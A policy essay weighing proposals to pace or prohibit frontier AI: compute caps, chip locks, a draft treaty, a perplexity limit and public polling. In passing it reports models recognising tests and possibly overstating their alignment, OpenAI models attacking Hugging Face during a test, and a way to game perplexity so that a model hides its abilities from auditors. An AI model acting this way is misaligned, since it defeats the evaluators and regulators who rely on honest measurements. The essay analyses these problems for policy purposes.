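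This is a serious objection to a pause that simply expires, like the one in the 2023 letter. Regulators could reduce the problem by raising the limit in stages, or by restricting chip production during the pause. But they would have to resist strong pressure to let companies use all the hardware they had bought.

Research ideas can also accumulate while training is delayed. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining will push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The company's other research continues in the meantime, so most of the progress isn't lost. This is one reason to slow AI research itself instead of only the largest training runs. Amodei's waiting period would do this, as would the caps on computing power for AI research that Lifland prefers.

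### Would rivals catch up?

The United States can't pace AI development for much longer than its lead lasts unless China slows down too. Lifland accepts this and concludes that making the risk very small probably requires an international deal. Hot Air uses the same point to argue that pacing is impossible, noting that Amodei's law would bind only American companies and that 33 researchers from Chinese companies and universities published a plan for recursive self-improvement two days before his September essay.

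The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* replies that American pacing would slow China too, though how much depends on how heavily Chinese companies rely on American models. *America First*, a newsletter article, goes further and asks whether the United States could pace the frontier alone, on the grounds that no other country can produce a frontier model.

Amodei wants to slow American AI while widening the American lead through tighter controls on chips, theft and distillation. He argues that a bigger lead over the next three to five years would leave more room for negotiation. But he fears the botnet within 6 to 12 months, so a lead that takes three years to build would come too late to allow the slowdown needed within a year.

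Sinha has another objection, based on a model by Roussel and colleagues in which a leader pauses while a weaker rival races. The rival stops once it fears catastrophe enough, but cutting off its chips doesn't have the same effect. Sinha complains that Amodei's essay devotes three paragraphs to chips but only one sentence to sharing information about incidents with Beijing. Evidence that persuades Chinese officials of the danger may do more to secure a deal than another export ban.

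### Who profits from a slower race?

Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was leading the commercial race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for pacing. A rule that makes every company wait tends to keep them in their present order, and it also favours those that can afford lawyers and evaluators. Sinha cites the economist George Stigler's argument that industries generally acquire regulation and have it run for their benefit, but adds that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March, which is hard to reconcile with a government captured by industry.

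Anthropic's lobbying is better evidence than its market position. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but says Anthropic has backed only one federal bill, an industry draft that would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models. By contrast, the November essay says states should generally be free to pass stronger rules and that obeying AI legislation shouldn't protect companies from liability. As an easy test, Bullock suggests writing the law Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

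A proposal can be good even if its proposers would profit from it, as seat-belt makers would from a seat-belt law. The proposers' commercial motive gives lawmakers a reason to write the rules and choose the evaluators themselves, but it isn't evidence of whether AI is dangerous.

### Slower progress towards the same thing

People who want a prohibition object to pacing mainly because of where it leads. Sanders compares AI development to a car racing towards a cliff, where easing off the accelerator isn't enough. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project add that regulators don't know how to tell whether a model will become dangerous. They fear that companies would carry on much as before "but now with a stamp of approval". In that case pacing could be worse than no rule, because it would reassure the public without making the models safer.

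Lifland proposes pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, using the pause to show China that the United States is serious, and trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. This answers part of Amodei's objection that a pause would let authoritarian states win, since the pause would end if it failed to produce a deal. But the plan requires officials to judge China's intentions correctly while the American lead is shrinking.

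Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, aren't certain that even pacing AI development would do more good than harm, especially if governments regulate badly. They would prepare now by giving officials a better view of automated AI research and developing ways to verify agreements. If that research crossed a danger threshold, they would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest work to safety or to spreading the benefits of existing AI.

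The July statement calls for similar preparation, and a prohibition would need much of it too. A government that can't tell how fast a company's AI is improving itself can't pace or forbid that improvement. According to ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, argues that nobody can yet measure the frontier, but he still prefers "pacing" to "pause".

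## Could a limit on AI be defined, checked and enforced?

A government that wants to pace or prohibit AI must define what companies may not do in terms an inspector can check. Intelligence is hard to measure, so most proposals limit compute instead. Aguirre compares advanced chips to enriched uranium because both are scarce, expensive and very hard to make. One company, ASML, makes the machines that etch the chips, TSMC manufactures the vast majority of them, and a few firms such as Nvidia, AMD and Google design them. Software, by contrast, costs almost nothing to copy and can cross borders in seconds.

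Compute is also easy to count, because an inspector can calculate the total from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. A thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips running at full speed do roughly 10^18 FLOP per second, or about 10^25 FLOP in four months.

### Aguirre's caps

Aguirre's March 2025 scheme limits both the total compute that goes into a model and how fast anyone may run it. The second limit matters because a company can make a finished model run faster or for longer by giving it more chips.

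| Rule | Training, total FLOP | Running, FLOP per second |
|---|---|---|
| Companies must report to a regulator | From 10^25 | From 10^18 |
| Small systems can escape strict liability | Up to 10^26 at most | Up to 10^19 at most |
| Nobody may go further | 10^27 | 10^20 |

No company had trained a model with 10^27 FLOP when Aguirre chose that number. An Epoch AI analyst quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimated that such a run would need at least 200,000 chips. OpenAI had about 500,000 in total at the time, so a company could hardly hide a run that large.

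Aguirre proposes that the US government quickly ask companies to stop any run that might exceed the cap, and within about a year require them to register every run above 10^25 FLOP. The United States, China and other chip-making countries would then negotiate the creation of an agency like the one that inspects nuclear plants.

He doesn't expect the caps to prevent AGI. He calls compute a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk. He intends the caps mainly to prevent a runaway to superintelligence. For AGI, he relies on licensing and liability. A developer would need government approval of its safety plan before training a system that is strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. Before releasing it, the developer would have to guarantee a limit on the risk of major harm and include an off switch that nobody can remove.

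Strict liability for such systems would be joint and several, so a victim could sue any company that helped build one, and the companies would divide the damages among themselves. Executives would be personally liable for gross negligence, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. Judges could also halt dangerous training before it hurt anyone, which partly answers the objection that nobody can sue after a catastrophe. Aguirre wants liability first because a legislature can clarify it without waiting for an agency to write detailed standards.

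### Checks built into the chips

Apple can remotely lock a stolen phone. Aguirre wants similar controls on AI chips. Each chip would hold a secret key that its owner couldn't read, and would use it to exchange signed messages with a "governor", either the chip's seller or a public agency.

This would let the governor check where a chip is by sending it a message and timing the signed reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 3,000 kilometres and the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The owner can make the chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it look closer than it is, because no signal travels faster than light. Timings from several stations narrow down the location.

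The governor could also license running time. A chip would do a fixed amount of calculation and then stop until it received new permission. If a company had to renew its licence every week, a regulator could shut down a dangerous model within a week by refusing the renewal. Several governments could share this power, for example by requiring signatures from any three of five.

A third control is proof of training, in which the chips sign a record of the code, data and compute used to train a model. An inspector could compare that record with what the company declared. Engineers could also limit which chips may connect to one another. Training a large model requires very fast links between thousands of chips, so such a limit would cap the size of a secret cluster.

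Researchers disagree about how soon any of this could work. Aguirre says today's chips already have the hardware for a first version, and that software updates could deliver many of the controls. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by four researchers at MIRI, points out that owners could decline the updates. It describes remote checking as at an early stage and proposes starting with inspectors who have physical access to the chips.

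The draft treaty is more convincing here. A chip lock might have to withstand a government with its own laboratories and years to work on it, whereas phone locks mostly have to keep out thieves. Chips already sold are a further difficulty, since inspectors would first have to find them.

Aguirre also expects complaints about privacy, and admits that his scheme looks a lot like nationalising computation. The governor would see how much calculation the chips did, but not the data or the models, so companies could keep their trade secrets. A government could still refuse a company licences for political reasons, although sharing the power among several governments would help.

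### What better algorithms do to a fixed cap

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates the improvement at about sixfold a year. Epoch AI explains that researchers make such estimates by combining models' capability scores with their training compute, and separating the gains due to more compute from those due to better software.

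At sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 6^1.75, or about 23, in the 21 months from March 2025 to December 2026. A model that would have needed Aguirre's full 10^27 FLOP in March 2025 therefore needs about 4 × 10^25 FLOP now.

The table repeats the calculation for two slower rates. Aguirre cited the 2.5-fold rate from research on image recognition, and the MIRI draft uses the threefold rate.

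| Yearly fall in compute needed | Needed in December 2026 | Needed in March 2030 | Falls below the 10^25 reporting line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 2 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^25 | Early 2030 |
| Threefold | 1.5 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^24 | Spring 2029 |
| Sixfold | 4 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^23 | Autumn 2027 |

Evidence from Anthropic suggests that the problem already exists. In December 2026 its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 FLOP. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) adds that these included models that set new performance records. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that many used far less than 10^26. Aguirre's cap would have allowed each of these models more than ten times the compute it used.

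If algorithms improve sixfold a year, a regulator would have to lower the cap by 14% every month to keep ability constant. A legislature couldn't do that, though an agency with delegated powers might. A fixed cap would still slow any company that reached it. Suppose compute for the largest runs would otherwise grow fourfold a year, so that effective compute, which includes the gains from algorithms, would grow 24-fold. The cap would remove the fourfold growth, leaving progress at 56% of its former speed on a logarithmic scale (ln 6 / ln 24). But most of Anthropic's 2026 models weren't near the cap, so it would not have slowed them.

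Aguirre had already conceded much of this. He wrote that if the trend in image recognition also held for the most capable systems, a compute limit wouldn't be useful for very long. Cheaper hardware would also make the caps harder to maintain, because the same compute would fit into ever smaller clusters. His proposed agency could lower the caps to compensate. He thought governments would need rules based on capability or risk if compute became largely irrelevant. He presented the caps as a way to gain time, and if the sixfold estimate is right, they would gain less than he had hoped.

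The liability scheme has a related gap because it exempts small systems. If regulators set the training compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP, most of the 2026 Claude models might fall below it, however autonomous and capable they were. To qualify for the exemption, Anthropic would also have to keep the models' running speed below the matching limit. Regulators could close the gap by dropping the exemption, but then a university training a modest model would need to prove it safe in some other way.

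### What counts as a model's compute?

Aguirre's definition of training compute is much broader than the usual one, and it could bring some of these models closer to the cap. He counts every calculation that could have affected the result, including those used to prepare the data. If an older model wrote some of the training text, the compute that trained the older model counts too. The count continues back to the point where a person significantly changed the material.

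Suppose a company uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train a new model, partly on text written by an older one. It used 6 × 10^26 FLOP to train the older model and 10^26 to have it write the text. The usual count is 5 × 10^25, which is above the reporting line but well below every other limit. Aguirre's count adds all three figures and comes to 7.5 × 10^26. If the new model then helps write the text for its successor, the successor's count starts at 7.5 × 10^26 and may reach the cap even if its own training takes little compute.

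The counting method matters because some of the gain in efficiency probably comes from training small models on the output of large ones. The usual count leaves out the compute used to train the large model, while Aguirre's adds it to the small model's total. Kaplan's figure presumably uses the usual count, so we can't tell how many Claude models would have exceeded 10^27 under Aguirre's definition.

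The broad definition would also cover some automated research, because when an AI writes the code that trains its successor, its calculations affect the result. Aguirre leaves out failed trial models that people discarded by their own judgement, but that exemption wouldn't obviously apply if an AI discarded them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face exchanged messages, so the running limit would likewise combine their compute wherever one agent's output shaped another's.

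However, a broad count is much harder to check, so it loses some of the simplicity that made compute attractive. Chips can record how many calculations they did, but not where a training text came from. Much of the web now contains text written by chatbots, and an auditor would have to decide how much of each chatbot's training to include. Companies would also have an incentive to have staff lightly edit AI-written data and call the edits a significant change.

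### A draft treaty to postpone superintelligence

The MIRI draft deals with better algorithms by restricting research as well as compute. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of Aguirre's cap. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. People could keep using existing models, and the coalition could exempt safe, specialised projects such as self-driving cars.

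These limits are strict even by the standards of 2025. The treaty would have banned training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released that January, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The treaty sets low thresholds because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and setting the limit too high could be fatal.

Anyone with more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed, sixteen chips would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. A small group could therefore break the monitoring rule fairly easily, but would struggle to complete a banned training run in secret.

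That protection depends on the research ban. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, then after four years the same 16 chips could match today's two-year run in nine days. Eventually, inspectors would have to monitor home computers, which the drafters consider neither clearly possible nor morally desirable. A single invention could also sharply reduce the compute needed. The drafters cite one estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut it by a factor of 7.2.

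The coalition would therefore forbid research that makes frontier AI more capable or undermines the checks. The drafters estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. To detect violations, governments would interview these people, protect whistleblowers and use intelligence services. Inspectors would also examine the methods used in permitted training runs, since an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

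Research on algorithms is much harder to detect than a data centre. It needs some compute for experiments, but small runs would be unmonitored. AI systems can now do a growing share of the research, so a government could also employ fewer people who might reveal the work. A ban on algorithm research would probably slow open research a great deal, because companies couldn't hire for it or publish it. It would be less effective against a secret state project, which is the case rivals would worry about most.

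Governments would combine sales records, power use, satellite images and surprise inspections to find the chips. Countries outside the coalition would face export controls on chips and chip-making machines. If a country openly broke the rules, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to other ways of disrupting the project. The draft treaty leaves those options open, so it carries some of the same dangers as the threats of sabotage that states might make without a treaty.

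Its drafters accept that it has serious drawbacks. People would lose benefits from better AI, inspectors might leak secrets, and the United States would give up its lead. Governments could abuse the power to watch researchers and control chips, though the drafters think an unrestricted race is more likely to lead to dictatorship. They also say no government had the political will to sign in 2025. Whether the two main rivals ever sign depends on how each weighs the risk of losing the race against the risk of losing control of AI.

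The worst problem in late 2026 is timing. The drafters say governments must act before anyone trains an AI that can substantially automate AI research. Once such an AI exists, governments would have to control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones, which requires more intrusive checks. Claude already "leads" about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development. By the drafters' reasoning, a treaty that did not restrict the use of the strongest existing models might no longer be enough.

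### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

A limit based on what a model can do wouldn't loosen each time algorithms improved. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a version of this in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* in November 2026. He suggested measuring how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen.

The measure averages the usual training penalty, −ln p, over many word fragments, where p is the probability the model gave to the fragment that came next. Suppose a model gave probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 to the four fragments that came next. The penalties are 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 1.39, and their average, called the loss or log-perplexity, is 1.04. Perplexity is e^1.04, or about 2.8. The model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely fragments each time, so lower is better.

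On OpenAI's main test text, the log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model, at about 0.76, began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Between GPT-3.5 and that model, perplexity, which is the effective number of choices a model is uncertain between, fell only from about 2.7 to 2.1, yet abilities went from fluent conversation to solving research problems. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

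He wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. Developers would then set the next limit. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman supported the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. According to Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek az emberi kontroll* (2026), developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold.

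Perplexity has one clear advantage over compute as the basis for a limit. If a company finds a way to train an equally good predictor with less compute, the perplexity stays the same and the limit doesn't need to change. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes a METR employee who preferred perplexity for this reason, though he wasn't sure it was the right measure for pacing.

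### Kaplan's objections

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes OpenAI's openness and publishes Anthropic's own loss figures. He calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. He mainly objects that it does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn from scores on their answers. The scores of OpenAI's own models on Anthropic's capability index, listed by IT之家, show how much loss misses.

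| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, which was more capable. The pattern is similar but smaller for Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which have almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Radar Digital notes that comparisons between companies are rough because the companies measure loss on different texts. That doesn't affect the comparison among OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz also points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in pretraining. A perplexity limit adopted in 2023 could have allowed most of OpenAI's progress in those years.

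Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining could make companies rely more on reinforcement learning, which depends on scoring that may reward the wrong behaviour. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, relays the concern that companies could use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

There is some evidence that bigger pretrained models behave better. Anthropic's automated misalignment score falls from 3.19 for the small Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, so a rule that kept pretraining small might lead to worse behaviour. But Kaplan acknowledges that the larger models are also better at noticing tests, so their scores may overstate how well they behave.

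His remaining worry is that companies would manipulate the number. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model assigns zero probability to any fragment containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

Auditors would notice that trick, but a milder one could be enough. Suppose a company trains a model to give 1% of fragments a thousandth of their proper probability. The penalty on each rises by 6.9, so the average rises by 0.07. A model with a true log-perplexity of 0.69 would then score 0.76 and appear no stronger than its predecessor. A short round of extra training after the test might restore its performance. Auditors would have to read the training code and data to catch this, and perhaps retrain the model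 to bring out abilities the company had hidden.

Larsen and colleagues still think the proposal would be good, because companies could amend a common standard as problems emerged. They would add limits on research into pretraining algorithms, because unused discoveries would otherwise pile up, as they can during a pause, and thieves could pass them to a rival. But they find it plausible that existing pretrained models are good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through later training alone. If so, a perplexity limit wouldn't prevent recursive self-improvement even if every company followed it honestly.

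OpenAI's and Anthropic's positions are closer than they appear in the exchange. Pachocki listed several weaknesses of perplexity, including that it doesn't count later training, and asked for other measurements alongside it. Kaplan would combine tests of finished models with checks on whether they can escape monitoring, measurements of how much AI speeds up research, outside evaluators and a waiting period before internal use. Neither proposal would have much effect without someone to enforce it, and OpenAI's post doesn't say who would decide that a company had crossed the limit.

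### Choosing what to limit

The easier a quantity is to count, the less it reveals about danger.

| What the rule limits | How clear is the line? | How could outsiders check? | Main way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Very clear, once the law says what to include | Chip counts, power use and inspections | Better algorithms |
| Perplexity | A single number, but only on an agreed text | Run the model on a secret text | More reinforcement learning |
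| Measured ability | Fairly clear for one test, disputed overall | Give the finished model new tests | Hide abilities, or add better tools afterwards |
| Autonomy | Vague | Inspect the model's permissions and software | Put the model in a loop after the inspection |
| AI-run research | Vague | Examine the company's internal records | Relabel the work, or have people approve it without reading |

Tests of finished models come closest to measuring what people fear, but a company has to train a dangerous model before anyone can test it. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test. A compute limit applies before training begins. Perplexity falls between the two, because developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

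Another problem is that some models can recognise when they are being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which did better on one of the company's tests also tended to behave better in real use, so the results were still informative. It adds that a test that seems realistic to one generation of models may look obviously artificial to the next. A legal threshold based on such tests would need constant revision, much like a compute cap.

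Autonomy alone is a poor threshold. Aguirre counts a system as strongly autonomous if someone could easily make it carry out long tasks without supervision. This definition sensibly covers a chatbot that needs only a simple loop to become an agent, but it also covers nearly every capable general model, so a limit on autonomy would in effect be a limit on ability.

A limit on AI-run research addresses recursive self-improvement most directly, but is the hardest for outsiders to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile account of Anthropic's slowdown, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date for its next training run or will see when the run starts. It says outsiders can't observe the 14-day wait either, and adds that Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt.

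Evaluators inside the company could check some of this, and so could ordinary financial law, as the same article partly concedes. In the documents for its share sale, Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month. False statements in such documents carry legal risk, so the writer believes that something really was delayed. A law requiring signed reports on automated research, with penalties for lying, would put similar pressure on companies that aren't selling shares.

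A regulator could combine these limits, using compute to find the companies it needs to inspect, and tests and research records to decide what each may do next. Most of the 2026 Claude models used too little compute to come near Aguirre's cap, but a reporting line at 10^25 FLOP could still have brought many of them to a regulator's attention. At the sixfold rate, though, an ability that took 10^27 FLOP in March 2025 will take less than 10^25 FLOP from autumn 2027. After that, a regulator would have to lower the line and inspect many more companies, or it would miss developers who could build such a model cheaply.

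## Who should decide, and what have publics and governments chosen so far?

Whoever sets a limit on AI, or declines to set one, decides how much danger everyone else has to live with. For now, a few company heads make most of that decision, and some of them have publicly estimated the odds of disaster. Amodei has given AI's future a one-in-four chance of going "really, really badly", according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. An opinion piece at Common Dreams (2026) gives Musk's estimate as 10–20%.

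### The consent argument

The same piece asks who would board an aeroplane whose manufacturer gave odds like that. A passenger could refuse to board, but nobody can opt out of a world that contains a superintelligence. Critics conclude that the companies need permission from the people they endanger, or from a government entitled to speak for those people. Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* reports that Phil Aroneanu, whose nonprofit is suing five AI companies, wants development frozen until Americans "have a say and a stake in its future".

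Taken literally, a rule that everyone must consent would forbid almost everything. Drivers endanger pedestrians who never agreed to the risk, and roads kill about 1.2 million people a year, or roughly one person in 7,000. Most people tolerate this because legislatures license drivers, set speed limits and require insurance. A 1% chance of human extinction would expose each person to about 70 times that yearly risk, and no insurer could compensate anyone afterwards. The consent argument is therefore more convincing as a demand for public approval than for unanimous agreement.

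One reply is that future patients also have a stake, since they never consented to wait for AGI's cures. But a patient's need for a treatment doesn't normally entitle a doctor to test it on the patient's neighbours. Americans seem to see merit in both sides. In a 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute, 83% called curing diseases a good reason to build expert-level AI, but 57% wanted nobody to build it, either ever or until it was proven safe and controllable.

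The public rarely consents to a technology in advance. Nobody voted on whether to adopt electricity or the internet. People learned what they were like by using them, and lawmakers dealt with the worst problems later. That approach works if a society can survive its mistakes. Where a mistake could kill many people at once, governments often require approval first, as they do for new drugs, airliners and nuclear reactors. Requiring prior approval for AGI would follow these precedents, though it would be stricter than how governments treated the internet.

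A harder objection to banning AGI is that the body enforcing the ban could itself become dangerous. A world body able to prevent AGI everywhere would need powers over chips and researchers like those in MIRI's draft treaty, and would also have to punish powerful states. Anyone who captured it could use these powers to help establish the permanent dictatorship it was supposed to help prevent. Its founders could limit its powers, for example by letting it inspect and report while its members decided on sanctions, but every such limit would also make it easier for a large state to block action against itself. The objection applies most strongly to a permanent world authority and much less to national laws or a treaty that expires.

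Supporters of fast AI development can also argue that Americans have already chosen it by electing Trump, who opposes a slowdown. His election does give him a better claim to decide than any company's chief executive has. But a vote for a president isn't a vote for each of his policies, and only about 4% of the people exposed to the risk live in the United States.

### Should company heads set the pace?

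Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere about the danger but still shouldn't set the pace. He expects Anthropic to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way. Like Sinha, he doubts the comparison with bank supervisors, because the government puts those supervisors in the banks. He expects Anthropic's evaluators, without government force behind them, to resemble Arthur Andersen, the auditor of Enron, the energy company whose accounting fraud came to light in 2001.

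Pay is part of the problem. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He argues that an evaluator who does similar work alongside Anthropic's staff for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for one of those jobs, and that evaluators paid as much as the staff would depend on the same investors.

METR has so far done better than this predicts, since it publicly called Anthropic's risk report far from adequate. But Karpf's argument doesn't depend on the evaluators being timid or corrupt, because Anthropic decides what to do about their findings either way.

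The best defence of letting companies pace AI development is that nobody else is doing it. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (September 2026) asked the companies to negotiate a shared pacing framework at once and let third parties verify it. They had sponsored AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California, but expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. They also said the framework shouldn't replace government action. On those terms, company pacing is a reasonable stopgap.

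### What Americans tell pollsters

The most detailed poll on superintelligence is *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence. A polling firm surveyed 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Respondents read that "superhuman AI" would significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks, and that supporters expect enormous benefits while critics warn of extreme risks.

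In a survey reported in Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, 30% of respondents said nobody should ever develop superintelligence. Another 34% would allow it only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe, and 5% wanted it as quickly as possible.

Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a total of 64%, which combines the two largest groups, people who never want superintelligence and people who would accept a safe one. In the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, its president, Max Tegmark, stretched the result further by saying that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure includes everyone who didn't pick the fastest option. About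 11% were content with normal business development, which is close to what the companies are doing now, and the pollsters classed another 16% as ambiguous.

The option of waiting for proof of safety is also easy to agree with because its wording leaves out the downsides of waiting and whether China would wait too. In the same survey, 59% called competition with other countries a good reason to build superhuman AI.

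Respondents also endorsed policies that conflict with each other. Although 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% backed an immediate pause, at least 64% wanted governments to regulate AI like software, which companies normally sell without prior approval.

The people who did best on the survey's quiz about what AI can already do were the most worried, which weakens the objection that the public doesn't understand AI. Among high scorers, 77% said the risk of AI becoming impossible to control was a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 52% of low scorers. By contrast, people who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert were unusually open to unrestricted development.

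### How the question changes the answer

Polls that ask simple questions about the speed of AI development get steady results. In February 2026, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% of US adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% at about the right pace and 2% too slowly, while 16% weren't sure. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported on a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, published in October, in which 64% said too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. Almost everyone in the second poll gave an opinion, so the undecided may have moved to "about right" or "too slow".

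An earlier pair of questions also shows that asking people to judge the current pace of AI development can give quite different results from asking which policy they prefer. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reported on a 2023 poll of 1,001 people in which 72% preferred slowing AI down and 8% preferred speeding it up. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* adds that a more detailed version of the question raised support for speeding up to 15% and left support for slowing down at 72%. But when the AIMS survey itself asked about the current pace, 30% thought it was fine, 2.5% thought it was too slow and 19% were uncertain, which leaves about half who thought it was too fast.

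Whether the question mentions China matters more. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* describes a December 2025 poll that asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between careful development to manage the risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose careful development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a September 2026 poll that asked 2,051 adults about the pace of development and competition with China separately. Most wanted AI development to slow down without stopping, and most also said the United States must develop AI faster than China. The United States can do both for long only if China slows down too.

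The answers a poll offers can also affect which one comes first. When Fox News asked who should oversee AI, the technology industry came first with 28%, but government was split into three options that together received 61%. State governments had 26%, Congress 24% and the president 11%. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, which included scientific organisations as an option, technology companies came fourth.

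Many people hold mixed views. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% agreed that it would have valuable ones, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

These polls are good evidence that most Americans want slower development and firmer control. They don't show that a majority wants to stop AI, or to ban superintelligence even if it were safe. They also don't measure what people in China, India or Nigeria would accept, although an AI catastrophe would affect them too.

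### Do worried people vote on it?

About eight in ten Americans in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But about four in ten trusted neither party on AI, and nearly two in ten trusted both equally. Among both Democrats and Republicans, only about half thought their own party was better equipped to handle it.

Democrats won back Congress in November 2026 and are stressing the need for AI regulation, according to Boston 25 News. Voters had many other reasons to choose a party, so the result doesn't show that AI decided the election.

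The clearest votes on AI were about data centres. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites a count of 41 local measures in 10 states on election day, almost all of which went against data centres. Opponents mostly complained about electricity bills, water and air pollution. In one poll reported in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 37% of people supported a new data centre in their area, but only 23% did if it added $5 a month to their energy bill, and 12% if it added $50. AI can clearly change how people vote when it costs their households money, but whether fear of superintelligence does the same is unknown.

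Concern about the pace of AI may be becoming more partisan. Between 29 May and 1 June, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In the AP-NORC poll that autumn, the shares were about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans. Between the two polls, Trump attacked calls for a slowdown. That could explain the wider gap, but so could the differences in pollster and question wording.

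### Which acts bind anyone?

Most of what governments have done about frontier AI since the summer of 2026 states an aim or records a promise.

| Act | Force in early December 2026 | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| State laws in New York, Illinois and California | Binding on companies | State governments |
| US review of models before release | Voluntary on paper, compulsory in at least one case | Federal government |
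| White House accord | Promise by six companies | Nobody |
| US–China channel for AI incidents | Promise by two governments | Nobody |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Recommendations | Chinese authorities, if they turn it into rules |
| Paris Call | Promise by six countries and ten companies | Nobody |
| British and UN proposals | Requests to other governments | Nobody |
| Lawsuit to halt development | None unless a judge grants it | A California court |

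### The United States

Trump rejected an AI slowdown the day after Amodei's September essay, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to Business Standard's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). A day later he called efforts to slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy". According to Common Dreams, he thought the only control AI needed was a strong, smart president with a high IQ. After meeting Xi Jinping in Washington later that month, Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports. He said the United States was ahead by a year or more, and he didn't want to risk that lead.

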